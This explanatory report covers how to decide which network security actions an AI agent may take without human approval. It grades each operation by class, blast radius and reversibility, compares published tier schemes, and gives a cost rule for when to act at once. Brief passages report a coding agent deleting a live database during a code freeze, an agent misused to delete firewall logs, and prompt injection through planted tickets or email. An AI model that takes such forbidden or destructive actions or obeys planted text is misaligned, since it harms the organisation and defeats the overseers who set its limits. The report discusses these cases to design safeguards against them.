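# Deciding what an AI agent may do on a network without human review

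## The agent, the network and the decision to be made

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little continuous human direction. Organisations connect such agents to their networks for security work such as reading activity records, scanning for weaknesses, changing firewall rules, disabling accounts and disconnecting machines during an attack. Some of these actions do little harm if the agent is wrong, but others can stop a factory or lock out a workforce. Before the agent goes live, somebody has to decide which actions it may take without a person reviewing them first, and an auditor or board member may later have to judge whether that decision was sound.

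The pressure to let the agent act without review comes mostly from the number of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. An agent can work through that many alerts and respond within seconds, but it makes mistakes just as quickly, and a wrong firewall rule takes effect before anyone has read about it.

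### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot act on a network by itself, so a program around it supplies a list of tools (search these records, start this scan, disable this account). When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it and returns the result to the model as text. The tools work because the program holds credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys that other systems accept, and those credentials set the outer limit of what the agent can do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, also lists external data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an agent, and notes that some agents can start other agents to handle pieces of a task.

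The cycle of reading, deciding and acting repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the program halts it. This cycle is usually called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues use ReAct in *CAI Fluency* (2025) for the open-source security agents they build.

Suppose an alert arrives at 02:10 because a laptop is running a program known for stealing passwords. The agent might first query the company's list of accounts to find out whose laptop it is, then the activity records to see where that person's account has signed in during the past hour. If the account has signed in to three servers, the model may request that the security software cut the laptop off from the network, and then that the account be disabled. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and a different answer to the first query would have led to a different second query.

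### The network it can reach

The example here is an invented manufacturer with 1,500 laptops, 80 servers and a factory control network. Computers that control physical equipment, such as the machines on this factory floor, are called operational technology. Of the company's 1,600 accounts, 12 belong to administrators, who can change almost anything, and 40 are service accounts, which software uses to sign in to other software. The other 1,548 are ordinary accounts.

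The company's agent can reach five systems. The first is the logs, which are records that machines and programs keep of events such as sign-ins, connections and errors. The second is a vulnerability scanner, which checks machines for known weaknesses, such as a missing update, and lists them but doesn't repair them.

The third is the firewall manager. A firewall stands between parts of a network and allows or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. The manager is the console where administrators edit those rules for many firewalls at once.

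The user directory is the central register of accounts, passwords and group memberships. Other systems check it to decide who may sign in, so disabling one account there can shut a person out of email, files and business applications at once. Endpoint security software runs on each laptop and server and monitors it for suspicious behaviour. It can also isolate the machine by cutting its network connections, so that an attack cannot spread from it. Isolating a machine, blocking a connection and disabling an account are all forms of containment.

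People still run all this. They work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. When the agent at the invented company asks this team for approval, the median wait is 20 minutes by day and 90 minutes at night.

### Automation and autonomy

Security teams automated their responses long before language models existed. They usually do this with playbooks, which are scripts of conditional steps. For example, if an email attachment matches known malware, a playbook might delete the message and isolate the machine that opened it. Playbooks handle routine phishing and malware well enough, but their fixed rules often fail when an attack follows a new pattern, according to Mohsin and colleagues.

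Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows a distinction from robotics, his own field, between automated systems, which carry out predefined tasks without intervention, and autonomous systems, which adapt to situations their designers never programmed. A robot arm that repeats one weld thousands of times is automated. He also gives an example from website testing, where an older scanner crawls the pages and flags whatever matches a known signature, while an AI agent can pick out the parts that look promising, write an attack for them, run it and interpret the outcome. He worries that a buyer who believes a scripted tool is autonomous may stop supervising it, and that the tool will then fail at the first thing outside its script.

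For someone setting permissions today, the opposite mistake, treating an agent as a faster playbook, is probably more harmful. A reviewer can read a playbook and approve every step in advance. Because an agent has no such script, the reviewer can approve only the actions available to it and the conditions on each.

Suppose the password-stealing program on the laptop at 02:10 was part of a security test that an administrator had announced in a ticket. A playbook would isolate the laptop anyway, unless its author had thought of that case. An agent may find the ticket and leave the laptop connected, but it may also do so because of a ticket that an attacker planted.

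### Authority, autonomy and when a person checks

In decisions about permissions, "autonomy" has a second meaning, unrelated to how adaptable the system is. It is how independently an agent may use its authority, which is what it has permission to do. A playbook that isolates machines without anyone's approval has a lot of autonomy in this sense but no adaptability. An agent that could run a whole investigation but must ask before it changes anything has little autonomy, even though it is adaptable.

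An agent's authority comes from its credentials and settings, and an instruction to the agent does not reduce it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had been told about the freeze but still had permission to delete the database. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving database recovery and adding a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot act.

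An agent's autonomy depends on when a person gets involved. With approval, a person says yes before each action. With supervision, the agent acts within limits that someone set earlier, while a person watches and can stop it. With audit, a person examines the record afterwards. Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether the speaker means approval or supervision. This seems right, since a vendor can promise a "human in the loop" and mean either.

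Ghanem also separates three human roles. An operator approves or performs single actions. A supervisor adjusts the agent's limits, watches it work within them and can halt it. An accountable owner decides which actions may run without approval, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the result. At a small company one person may hold two of these roles, but Ghanem wants the owner to be outside the team that builds or runs the agent.

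### Five levels and four permission tiers

A common scale for autonomy in security work has five levels, from L0 to L4. Four permission tiers are enough, because an agent that only advises and an agent that plays no part both lack permission to act. In tier 1, the agent acts alone and software logs what it did. In tier 2, it acts alone within written limits, and software notifies a person at once. In tier 3, a person approves each action first. In tier 4, the agent has no permission to act.

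| Level | Who acts | When a person checks | Permission tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4, independent | The agent | Afterwards, by audit of the log | 1 |
| L3, conditional | The agent, within written limits | During or just after the action, with power to stop or reverse it | 2 |
| L2, supervised | The agent, once a person approves | Before each action | 3 |
| L1, advisory | A person, on the agent's recommendation | The person makes the decision | 4 |
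| L0, manual | A person, without the agent | The person makes the decision | 4 |

The two sets of numbers run in opposite directions, so the lowest tier number goes with the most freedom. These tiers are unrelated to the ones security operations centres often use for their analysts. The L2 label can also mislead, because "supervised" there means approval of every action, while watching, the ordinary sense of the word, belongs to L3.

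The most important step is from L2 to L3, or from tier 3 to tier 2, because the agent then starts to act on cases that no person has seen.

### Where the scale comes from

Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank, who studied how people control machines, described ten levels of automation. Sheridan later said that readers had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The main objection to using any single scale, given in an essay hosted by the STS Roundtable, is that it covers only cases where more automation has to mean less human control.

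*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the ladder separately to four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate the four to different degrees. In the laptop case, pulling the logs is acquisition, concluding that someone has stolen a password is analysis, choosing isolation is selection, and cutting the connection is implementation. The invented company could automate the first three and keep the fourth for a person. It would still depend on the agent, because the person would be judging a case that the agent had assembled. The paper makes a similar point about automation in general, that it changes what people do and does not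 simply replace them.

The numbered levels became popular because of cars. The engineering body SAE International issued its standard in January 2014, with six levels from no automation to full automation. SAE International's *Automated Driving* places the important division in its summary table between level 2, where the human driver still monitors the road, and level 3, where the system performs the entire driving task and the human must respond when it requests help. At level 4, the system can handle the driving even if the human does not respond.

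Two details in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current revision, apply well to networks. First, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can operate at different levels on one trip. Second, a level describes the role the human is supposed to play, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. Likewise, a tier 3 designation means that someone should be checking each request, but it does not show that anyone is.

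Mohsin and colleagues adapted the driving levels to security operations in 2025, with five levels from manual work to nearly full autonomy. They also offer a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λ terms are weights. Trust combines how explainable the system is, its past performance and how uncertain it is. One difficulty is that greater trust can raise an action's autonomy level even though the damage from a wrong action stays the same. For example, suppose an action has a complexity of 0.4 and a high risk of 0.8, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.70, which falls in Level 3 (supervision). With trust at 0.9, autonomy is 0.94, which falls in Level 4 (audit). At full trust, risk has no effect on autonomy.

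The formula's treatment of complexity is also a problem. The framework gives the investigation of a previously unknown flaw an autonomy of only 0.1 to 0.3 because the task is hard. But an agent that investigates by reading logs changes nothing on the network, however hard the task is. Its conclusion may well be wrong, which starts to matter when someone, or the agent itself, acts on it. The formula is a useful reminder to consider an agent's track record, but it is a poor way to set permissions.

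The levels themselves are sounder, provided they are applied to one action at a time. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their Level 2 with a system that isolates an infected machine automatically but waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. If each action is graded separately, isolating an ordinary machine is L3 and isolating a critical server is L2.

Rating each task separately also settles an argument about XBOW, an AI system that searches for security flaws and reached the top of a public leaderboard. Its makers called it fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches objected that their security team had reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before submitting any, and on his six-level scale a mandatory human step rules out the top level. The search ran at about L4 and the submission at L2. A single label for the whole system hides that difference, which is a good reason to distrust such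 labels in a sales document.

### What the company has to decide

The invented company therefore needs to assign a tier to each action its agent could take through the five systems, and to specify which machines, accounts, addresses, times and quantities each permission covers. A permission to "isolate machines" is too broad to grade when it covers both a sales laptop and a server the factory depends on.

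The waiting times make the choice harder than it looks in the table. In tier 3, the median wait for approval at night is an hour and a half, so a request the agent raises at 02:10 would typically be answered at about 03:40. Tier 2 removes the wait by letting the agent act and then notify staff. But if the night staff read notifications no faster than they answer approval requests, the agent's action will typically stand for an hour and a half before anyone can reverse it. During that time, tier 2 differs from tier 1 only in its written limits. A car at SAE's level 3 has a driver in the seat, but the company can't rely on anyone being available to respond to the agent. Its limits therefore have to include what the agent does when it reaches one of them and nobody answers.

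## List the agent's actions and grade each one

Vendors usually describe an agent's access as a list of tools, such as "firewall manager" or "endpoint security". These are too broad to grade, because the same tool can be used for actions of very different seriousness. The invented company's agent could use the endpoint security software to isolate a laptop, isolate a server, kill a running program, quarantine a file or run a script. The company has to split each tool into single operations before assigning tiers.

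### From tools to single operations

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that skipped this step. It wanted an agent to install software updates, so it let the agent write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider then asked the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deleted the logs because its permission to install patches also allowed that.

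Finding the operations means listing every command a tool accepts and checking which settings widen the command's effect. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) gives the example of a bulk delete, which is far more dangerous without a filter than with one. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied the same idea to 536 published tools. Each tool starts with the grade of the most serious thing it can do, and a command gets a lower grade only if it matches a rule for a narrow, safer form. Any command the software doesn't recognise gets the most serious grade.

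Using the labels that makers give their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", would save a lot of work, but the labels may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their draft grades for 481 tools and found differences for 118. For 20 tools, the makers' labels would have let the agent proceed where the draft grades required approval. The draft grades may be wrong too. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the others as more serious. Some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as who would carry out the repair and whether an outsider might see the change. Whoever grades the company's operations should write those assumptions next to the grade.

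The company can stop splitting an operation when its worst case deserves the same tier as its ordinary case. "Disable an account" fails this check and should be split into three operations, one for ordinary employees' accounts, one for the 12 administrators' accounts and one for the 40 service accounts.

### Five classes of action

It helps to sort the operations into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. A read queries data, such as logs or tickets. A write makes a change that the agent can undo by itself. A send communicates with anyone outside the team that runs the agent, including other staff at the company. A spend commits money or paid computing capacity. A delete removes or destroys something that the agent can't restore by itself.

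Some actions that look like reads also send data out. If the agent checks a suspicious address with an outside service, the query reveals what the company is investigating, and even a request for a web page can carry data out in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions different rules would have paused. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A rule that only distinguished reads from writes would have paused 18 of those actions. A second rule, which also paused requests to unapproved outside destinations once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine pauses to the first rule's 1,895. The second rule caught the other 11 harmful actions because it treated web requests as a possible way to send data out.

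Writes and deletes are harder to tell apart. An operation is a write if the agent could reverse every change it makes in the system it acts on, working within that system, with its existing permissions and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it is a delete. Turning off a firewall rule is therefore a write, but removing the rule is a delete because the agent would need a record of what the rule contained to restore it.

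By this test, isolating a machine is a write, since the agent can reconnect it from the same console. Killing a process, meaning a running program, is a delete because whatever the program held in memory is lost, even if the computer restarts the program within seconds. That loss doesn't matter for a stuck web server, but if an attacker planted the program, the memory may be the only evidence of what it did. Although both are deletes, the company could let the agent restart stuck web servers alone and still require approval before it kills a suspicious program.

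Quarantining a file also counts as deleting it, because the endpoint software moves the file into a protected store and discards it after a set number of days. Until then, the file can be recovered only from that store.

Granting a permission is classed as a write, because the agent can withdraw the permission later. But withdrawing it won't undo whatever the holder did in the meantime, such as copying a customer database. The class covers only the change in the directory, so the company has to record that harm separately.

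An action can also fall into two classes. For example, disabling a supplier's account and emailing the supplier about it is both a write and a send. If the company allows the agent to disable accounts in tier 2 but requires approval for outside email, the stricter tier governs the whole action. The company could also split the action, so that the agent disables the account at once and a person sends the email. A script belongs to every class that its commands fall into. When nobody can predict what a script will do, a person should read it and approve each run.

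### Why a backup does not change the class

An action's class describes what the agent has permission to do, so a saved copy does not make quarantining a file a write. The same command destroys the file for good if the copy has expired or somebody has misconfigured the backup store. If backups could change the class, any team could make a dangerous permission look harmless by adding one. A backup can still justify a more permissive tier, and it belongs in the record as a safeguard so that a reviewer can check whether it works.

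Waghmare and Sufi instead let a saved copy move an action into a milder grade, provided that software confirms the copy exists before each command. If the confirmation fails, the stricter grade applies again. This is more careful than trusting that a backup exists, but their own experiments show that a restore can destroy later changes. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else later edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved version erased both edits in all four variants of the file. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row added afterwards, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

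The company would have the same problem with its firewalls, because restoring last night's rules to reverse one bad deletion would also remove every rule that administrators had added since. Waghmare and Sufi had better results with a procedure that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

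Changing the operation is a surer way to get a milder class. The company can withdraw the agent's permission to remove firewall rules and allow it only to turn them off. A person can remove the disabled rules once it is clear that nothing has broken.

### Blast radius and reversibility

Operations in the same class can differ in how much harm a mistake would cause. For example, isolating a sales laptop and isolating a server that runs the factory are both writes. The company therefore also needs to grade each action by blast radius and reversibility. Blast radius is how much a wrong action could damage, from one user to the whole organisation. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action faster than its damage spreads.

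Reversibility in this sense depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. Reconnecting a machine takes seconds, but at night it can take 90 minutes for somebody to respond. If the agent wrongly isolates a sales laptop at 02:10, someone will probably reconnect it well before its owner starts work. If it wrongly isolates a server that the factory depends on, production may stop within minutes and stay stopped until somebody responds. Only the laptop's isolation is reversible in practice, even though the command and the undo button are the same for both machines.

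Waghmare and Sufi put any change to access, credentials or availability in their second most serious grade, "hard to recover", and recommend approval for each one. Under that rule, the agent could never isolate even a single laptop without approval. They acknowledge that the grade combines actions that need a person to recover from them with a blanket category for access and availability. Measuring blast radius separately avoids this problem.

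Blast radius also depends on the environment the agent acts in. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets different tiers by environment for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. An agent may make changes on its own in development, must notify someone of changes in staging (the rehearsal copy of the live system), and needs approval for changes in production. Deletes need approval in development and staging, and the agent can't make them in production.

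Read access can also do widespread damage, since an agent that can search every mailbox can expose all of them. It also carries the risk of prompt injection, where someone plants text in what the agent reads to steer what it does. A planted instruction can trigger any action the agent may take without approval. If the agent reads inbound email, the company should require approval for actions that could do serious harm, or limit them tightly.

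### What the six agencies recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published guidance on behalf of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under the guidance, designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person must also approve those with high stakes.

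The agencies leave each organisation to assess the impact, likelihood and reversibility of an agent's actions and decide which ones need human approval. They give system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that do. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

The agencies' advice to give agents "only low-risk tasks" makes most sense as a rule about what an agent may do alone, with more serious actions needing human approval. Taken literally, the advice would rule out almost all containment by an agent, and the controls the agencies describe for high-stakes actions would be pointless. Even the looser reading is more cautious than most of the security industry's plans for agents.

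The weakest part of the advice is the reliance on several agents agreeing, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that judged which of two answers was better. They use a standard formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The group counts as n independent judges if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The researchers made ten judges out of five smaller models by prompting each model in two ways. The judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4.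 They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models from the same developer share more of their errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among three of Google's (0.40). Neither experiment involved security actions, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Ghanem recommends checks that don't use a language model, where they exist, because they don't have the same weaknesses. For the company, that could be a fixed rule that prevents agents from isolating any server on the factory's list, however many of them agree to do it.

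### Four published schemes compared

Several groups have published their own tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, written for Amazon's cloud customers, sorts actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve". *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for security teams in finance. In *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a separately trained program decides how to investigate an alert, while language models explain and check the result. Ghanem sets the highest level allowed for an action based on its consequence, reversibility and urgency, whether an independent check exists, and how much an attacker could influence its inputs.

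| Scheme | Agent acts without approval | Person approves first | Reversible containment | Tests of the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Low-risk, reversible actions; medium-risk actions, with notice to operators | High-risk or irreversible actions | Not placed by name; depends on the risk | None reported |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Look-ups, summaries and sorting of alerts | Medium-impact actions; a named approver for severe ones | An analyst must countersign | Planned but not run |
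| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Read-only queries; reversible containment | Disconnecting a machine; shutting down part of the network | Automatic, once a second model has checked it | None; tests covered detection and speed |
| Ghanem | Ranking alerts; blocking a source for a limited time | Isolating a live system that has no tested way back | Automatic within limits, if restoration has passed a test | None; offered as hypotheses |

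All four let the agent gather and sort information alone, and all four want a person to approve serious actions that are hard to undo. They differ on reversible containment, which is the case the company most needs to settle. Fatouros and colleagues would make the agent wait for an analyst. Vallabhaneni and colleagues would let it proceed after a check by another model, but that check is weaker if both models make the same errors. For Ghanem, the answer depends on whether the organisation has tested its method for restoring the machine. This seems the most useful of the three approaches, because the company can find out whether it has done that test.

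The schemes also differ on what counts as reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify quarantining an inbox as reversible but disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although an administrator can reconnect it. Elsewhere in the paper, they require a person's approval for any configuration change, which would cover much of what their middle tier allows.

None of these tiers is based on a test. Vallabhaneni and colleagues come closest, with a system they tested on eight days of recorded network activity that included staged attacks. Of its attack verdicts, 9% were false alarms (0.91 precision), and it missed 13% of the attacks (0.87 recall). The experiment didn't test automatic containment, because the trained program could choose only among four kinds of look-up and a final verdict. The paper's median of 6.3 seconds for a full response covers only the time until a recommendation appears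 on the analyst's screen, which is when the 90-minute wait at the invented company would start.

Fatouros and colleagues propose testing whether the system sends each action to its assigned tier. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the assignments were right.

### Why the agent's confidence should not choose the tier

In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main agent picks the tier itself, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility and its own confidence in its finding. In their worked example, an email requesting a €184,000 transfer seems to impersonate a client. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, which sends the case to an analyst. This method could let an overconfident agent skip the analyst, and it conflicts with the six agencies' advice that people should decide when approval is needed.

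Agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then had the same models estimate the probability that the finished work was correct. One model succeeded on 22% of the tasks and predicted 77%. Another succeeded on 35% and predicted 73%. Across all the models and methods of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. If estimates for containment decisions followed the same pattern, a rule that let the agent act at 0.7 or higher would allow about six in ten of the wrong isolations.

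Recalibration, which scales the numbers down to match the real success rate, solves only part of the problem, because the estimates also did little to separate good work from bad. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished work. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats stated confidence as useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability. Newer models have since overtaken the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested, and may judge themselves better.

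Security research provides more direct evidence. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and let a language model close any alert it classified as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The model removed 90% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks it processed. It dismissed more when attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9 from a separate program recovered only about a third of the dismissed attacks.

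Canale got much better results when fixed rules acted before the model. The rules sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts, and the model handled the rest. In three simulated networks, the model erased none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide, and in three new networks it erased four. Part of the improvement came from giving the model less to decide, since 80% of the detected attacks in the first three networks reached analysts regardless of the model's conclusions. Limiting the model's decisions in this way is a reason to favour the design when setting permissions.

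The company can still send a tier 2 action to a person when the agent's confidence is low, but it should never move a tier 3 action into tier 2 just because the agent is confident.

### Provisional grades for the company

Ten of the company's operations might be graded as follows.

| Operation | Class | Blast radius | Can someone undo it before the damage spreads? | Provisional tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
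| Search sign-in logs | Read | Whatever the logs reveal | It changes nothing | 1 |
| Scan office laptops for missing updates | Read | Some extra traffic | Yes, by stopping the scan | 1 |
| Close an alert as benign | Write | A missed attack, possibly company-wide | Only if someone looks at it again | 2 |
| Block one outside address for an hour | Write | Everyone who needs that address | Yes, the block expires | 2 |
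| Remove a firewall rule | Delete | Any application that relies on it | Only with a saved copy | 3 |
| Isolate one laptop | Write | One user | Usually | 2 |
| Isolate a server the factory needs | Write | The factory | No | 3 |
| Disable one ordinary account | Write | One user | Usually | 2 |
| Disable a service account | Write | Every program that uses it | Often not | 3 |
| Give an account administrator rights | Write | The whole company | No, the holder may already have used them | 4 |

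Anyone can reopen closed alerts, but people rarely look at them, so a mistake may last until the attack becomes obvious. Closing alerts belongs in tier 2 only if a rule outside the model keeps high-risk alerts open. Granting administrator rights is in tier 4 partly because an agent that can do so could widen its own permissions. The six agencies want organisations to prohibit that, and Ghanem likewise says only people should change an agent's limits.

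The grades most open to dispute are for isolating a laptop and disabling an ordinary account. Fatouros and colleagues would require an analyst to approve both, as would Waghmare and Sufi. Both actions are provisionally in Tier 2 because a 90-minute wait at night gives an attacker time to spread. That could change once the company has compared the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake.

It also depends on a limit on how many laptops the agent may isolate, which the table leaves out. The blast radius of a single isolation is "one user", but the permission allows the agent to repeat it. An agent that wrongly isolated a laptop every ten seconds would cut off 540 of the company's 1,500 laptops in the 90 minutes before anyone responded. Without a limit, isolating laptops belongs in tier 3.

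## Work out when acting at once beats waiting for a person

The company provisionally lets its agent isolate a laptop without approval, because an attacker could spread during the 90-minute wait for a person at night. An attacker could also spread from a factory server, but the agent has to ask before isolating one. To justify this difference, the company needs to compare, for each type of machine, the harm an attacker could do during the wait with the harm of isolating the machine by mistake.

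### The rule

Suppose the agent has an alert and could either act at once or ask a person first. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the threat is real
- F, the cost of acting on a false alarm
- D, the extra damage that a real attack does while the agent waits for an answer
- c, the share of false alarms that a reviewer would stop
- R, the cost of the review, which is mostly staff time

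If the agent acts at once, the company pays F whenever the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the agent waits, the company pays for the review, suffers D when the threat is real, and still pays F for the false alarms that get past the reviewer. That comes to pD + (1 − p)(1 − c)F + R. A machine under real attack ends up isolated either way, so the cost of isolating it cancels out. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

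(1 − p)cF < pD + R

The left side is what the reviewer saves by catching mistakes. The right side is what the review costs in extra damage and staff time. When R is close to zero, the two sides are equal at

p* = cF / (cF + D)

The agent should act at once if p is above this threshold and wait if p is below it.

Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) argued in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that a system should respond to an attack only if the damage would exceed the cost of responding. They gave an attack that takes full control of a machine 100 points for damage and 40 to 60 for response. A scan that looks for weaknesses got 2 points for damage and 5 to 7 for response, so their system logged scans but did not respond to them. They suggested scoring a wrong response as a denial-of-service attack, because both shut out legitimate users.

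In simulated attacks on a military network, a system that responded selectively lost about 9% less than one that responded to every attack it detected. However, the researchers assumed that a correct response prevented all the damage, so their experiment did not measure the harm caused by delay.

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) ranks possible responses with a newer formula, 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact. In its example, isolating a workstation scores 0.599 and disabling its user's account scores 0.498. The score helps an agent choose between responses, but it leaves out p, so isolating the workstation would score 0.599 even if the alert were almost certainly false.

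### Three cases

These costs, like the company, are invented. Wrongly isolating a laptop might cost $500 in lost work and help-desk time, while an attacker who spreads from a compromised laptop during the wait might do $20,000 of extra damage. If reviewers stop half of the false alarms, cF is $250 and the threshold is 250/20,250, or 1.2%. The agent should therefore isolate the laptop even if 98 out of 100 such alerts are false. Adding $30 for the reviewer's time lowers the threshold only to 1.1%.

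Wrongly isolating a central server that the factory depends on might cost $400,000 in lost production, and waiting might allow $50,000 of extra damage. Reviewers are likely to be more careful with this server, so suppose they stop 90% of the false alarms. The threshold is then 360,000/410,000, or 88%.

When an agent clears out unused firewall rules, no attack is under way, so nothing gets worse during the wait and D is zero. Here p is the chance that a rule is unused. Review is worthwhile unless it costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose the agent is right about 98% of rules, removing one that is still in use costs $20,000, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Each review then saves $200 on average and costs perhaps $30. If the agent only turned the rule off, so that staff could restore it quickly, a mistake might cost $1,000. The review would then save just $10, less than it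 costs, so the agent might as well act alone.

The threshold also depends on how good the reviewers are, which can mislead whoever sets the permissions. If tired reviewers stopped only 10% of false alarms about the server, the server's threshold would fall from 88% to 44%. Acting at once would look better, although the agent would be no more accurate. The company should respond by improving the review.

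The rule also assumes that reviewers never reject real threats. If they rejected 5% of them, and each rejection led to another $2 million of damage, waiting would cost an extra $100,000 per real attack. The server's threshold would then be 71%. How many errors reviewers catch in practice depends on how the approval step is designed.

### How often an alert is right

Whether an alert clears these thresholds depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose the company's software examines 10,000 events, 10 of which are real attacks. It detects 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless events. That produces about 10 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so an alert is right only 9% of the time:

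p = 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09

This is enough to isolate the laptop but nowhere near enough to isolate the server.

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. People tend to overlook this and assume that a 99% accurate detector is right 99% of the time. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how this familiar statistical error affects computer security. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if the detector flagged all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, 98% would be false. His figures were assumed, but the same arithmetic applies wherever attacks are rare.

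Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector much more than its detection rate does. If the company's software caught every attack, for example, its alerts would be right 9.1% of the time instead of 9.0%. To reach the server's 88%, the company would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless events to about one in 7,300.

For the same reason, a vendor's accuracy figure may not hold on the buyer's network. The 91% precision that Vallabhaneni and colleagues reported would be just above the server's threshold. But if attacks were a tenth as common on the company's network as in their data, and their system had the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about half of its attack verdicts would be correct.

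The agent can also judge an alert more accurately by investigating before it decides. Suppose it runs a check that comes back suspicious for 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. If the result is suspicious, the alert has a 64% chance of being real. If a second, equally good check is also suspicious, the chance rises to 97%. The second figure holds only if the checks are independent, and two searches of the same log may not be, especially if an attacker can write to it.

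Spending a minute on such checks is often better than immediately acting on the alert or sending it to a person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes detection useless.

The company should estimate p from its own record of how often similar alerts turned out to be real, not from the agent's stated confidence.

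### How fast attackers move

D is harder to estimate than p because it depends on what an attacker would do in the next 20 or 90 minutes. The best-known evidence is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest case at 27 seconds.

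Against attackers moving at that average speed, daytime approval would come in time only if the company noticed the attack within the first nine minutes. At night, the wait for approval is about three times as long as the average breakout time.

The 29-minute average covers only incidents in which CrowdStrike saw an attacker move between machines, according to Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026). It excludes attacks that never spread, so using it for every alert would overstate D.

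Some attacks do their damage without spreading between machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Elastic, another security company, examined 27 cases involving password-stealing programs. The attackers signed in with the stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infection, according to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*.

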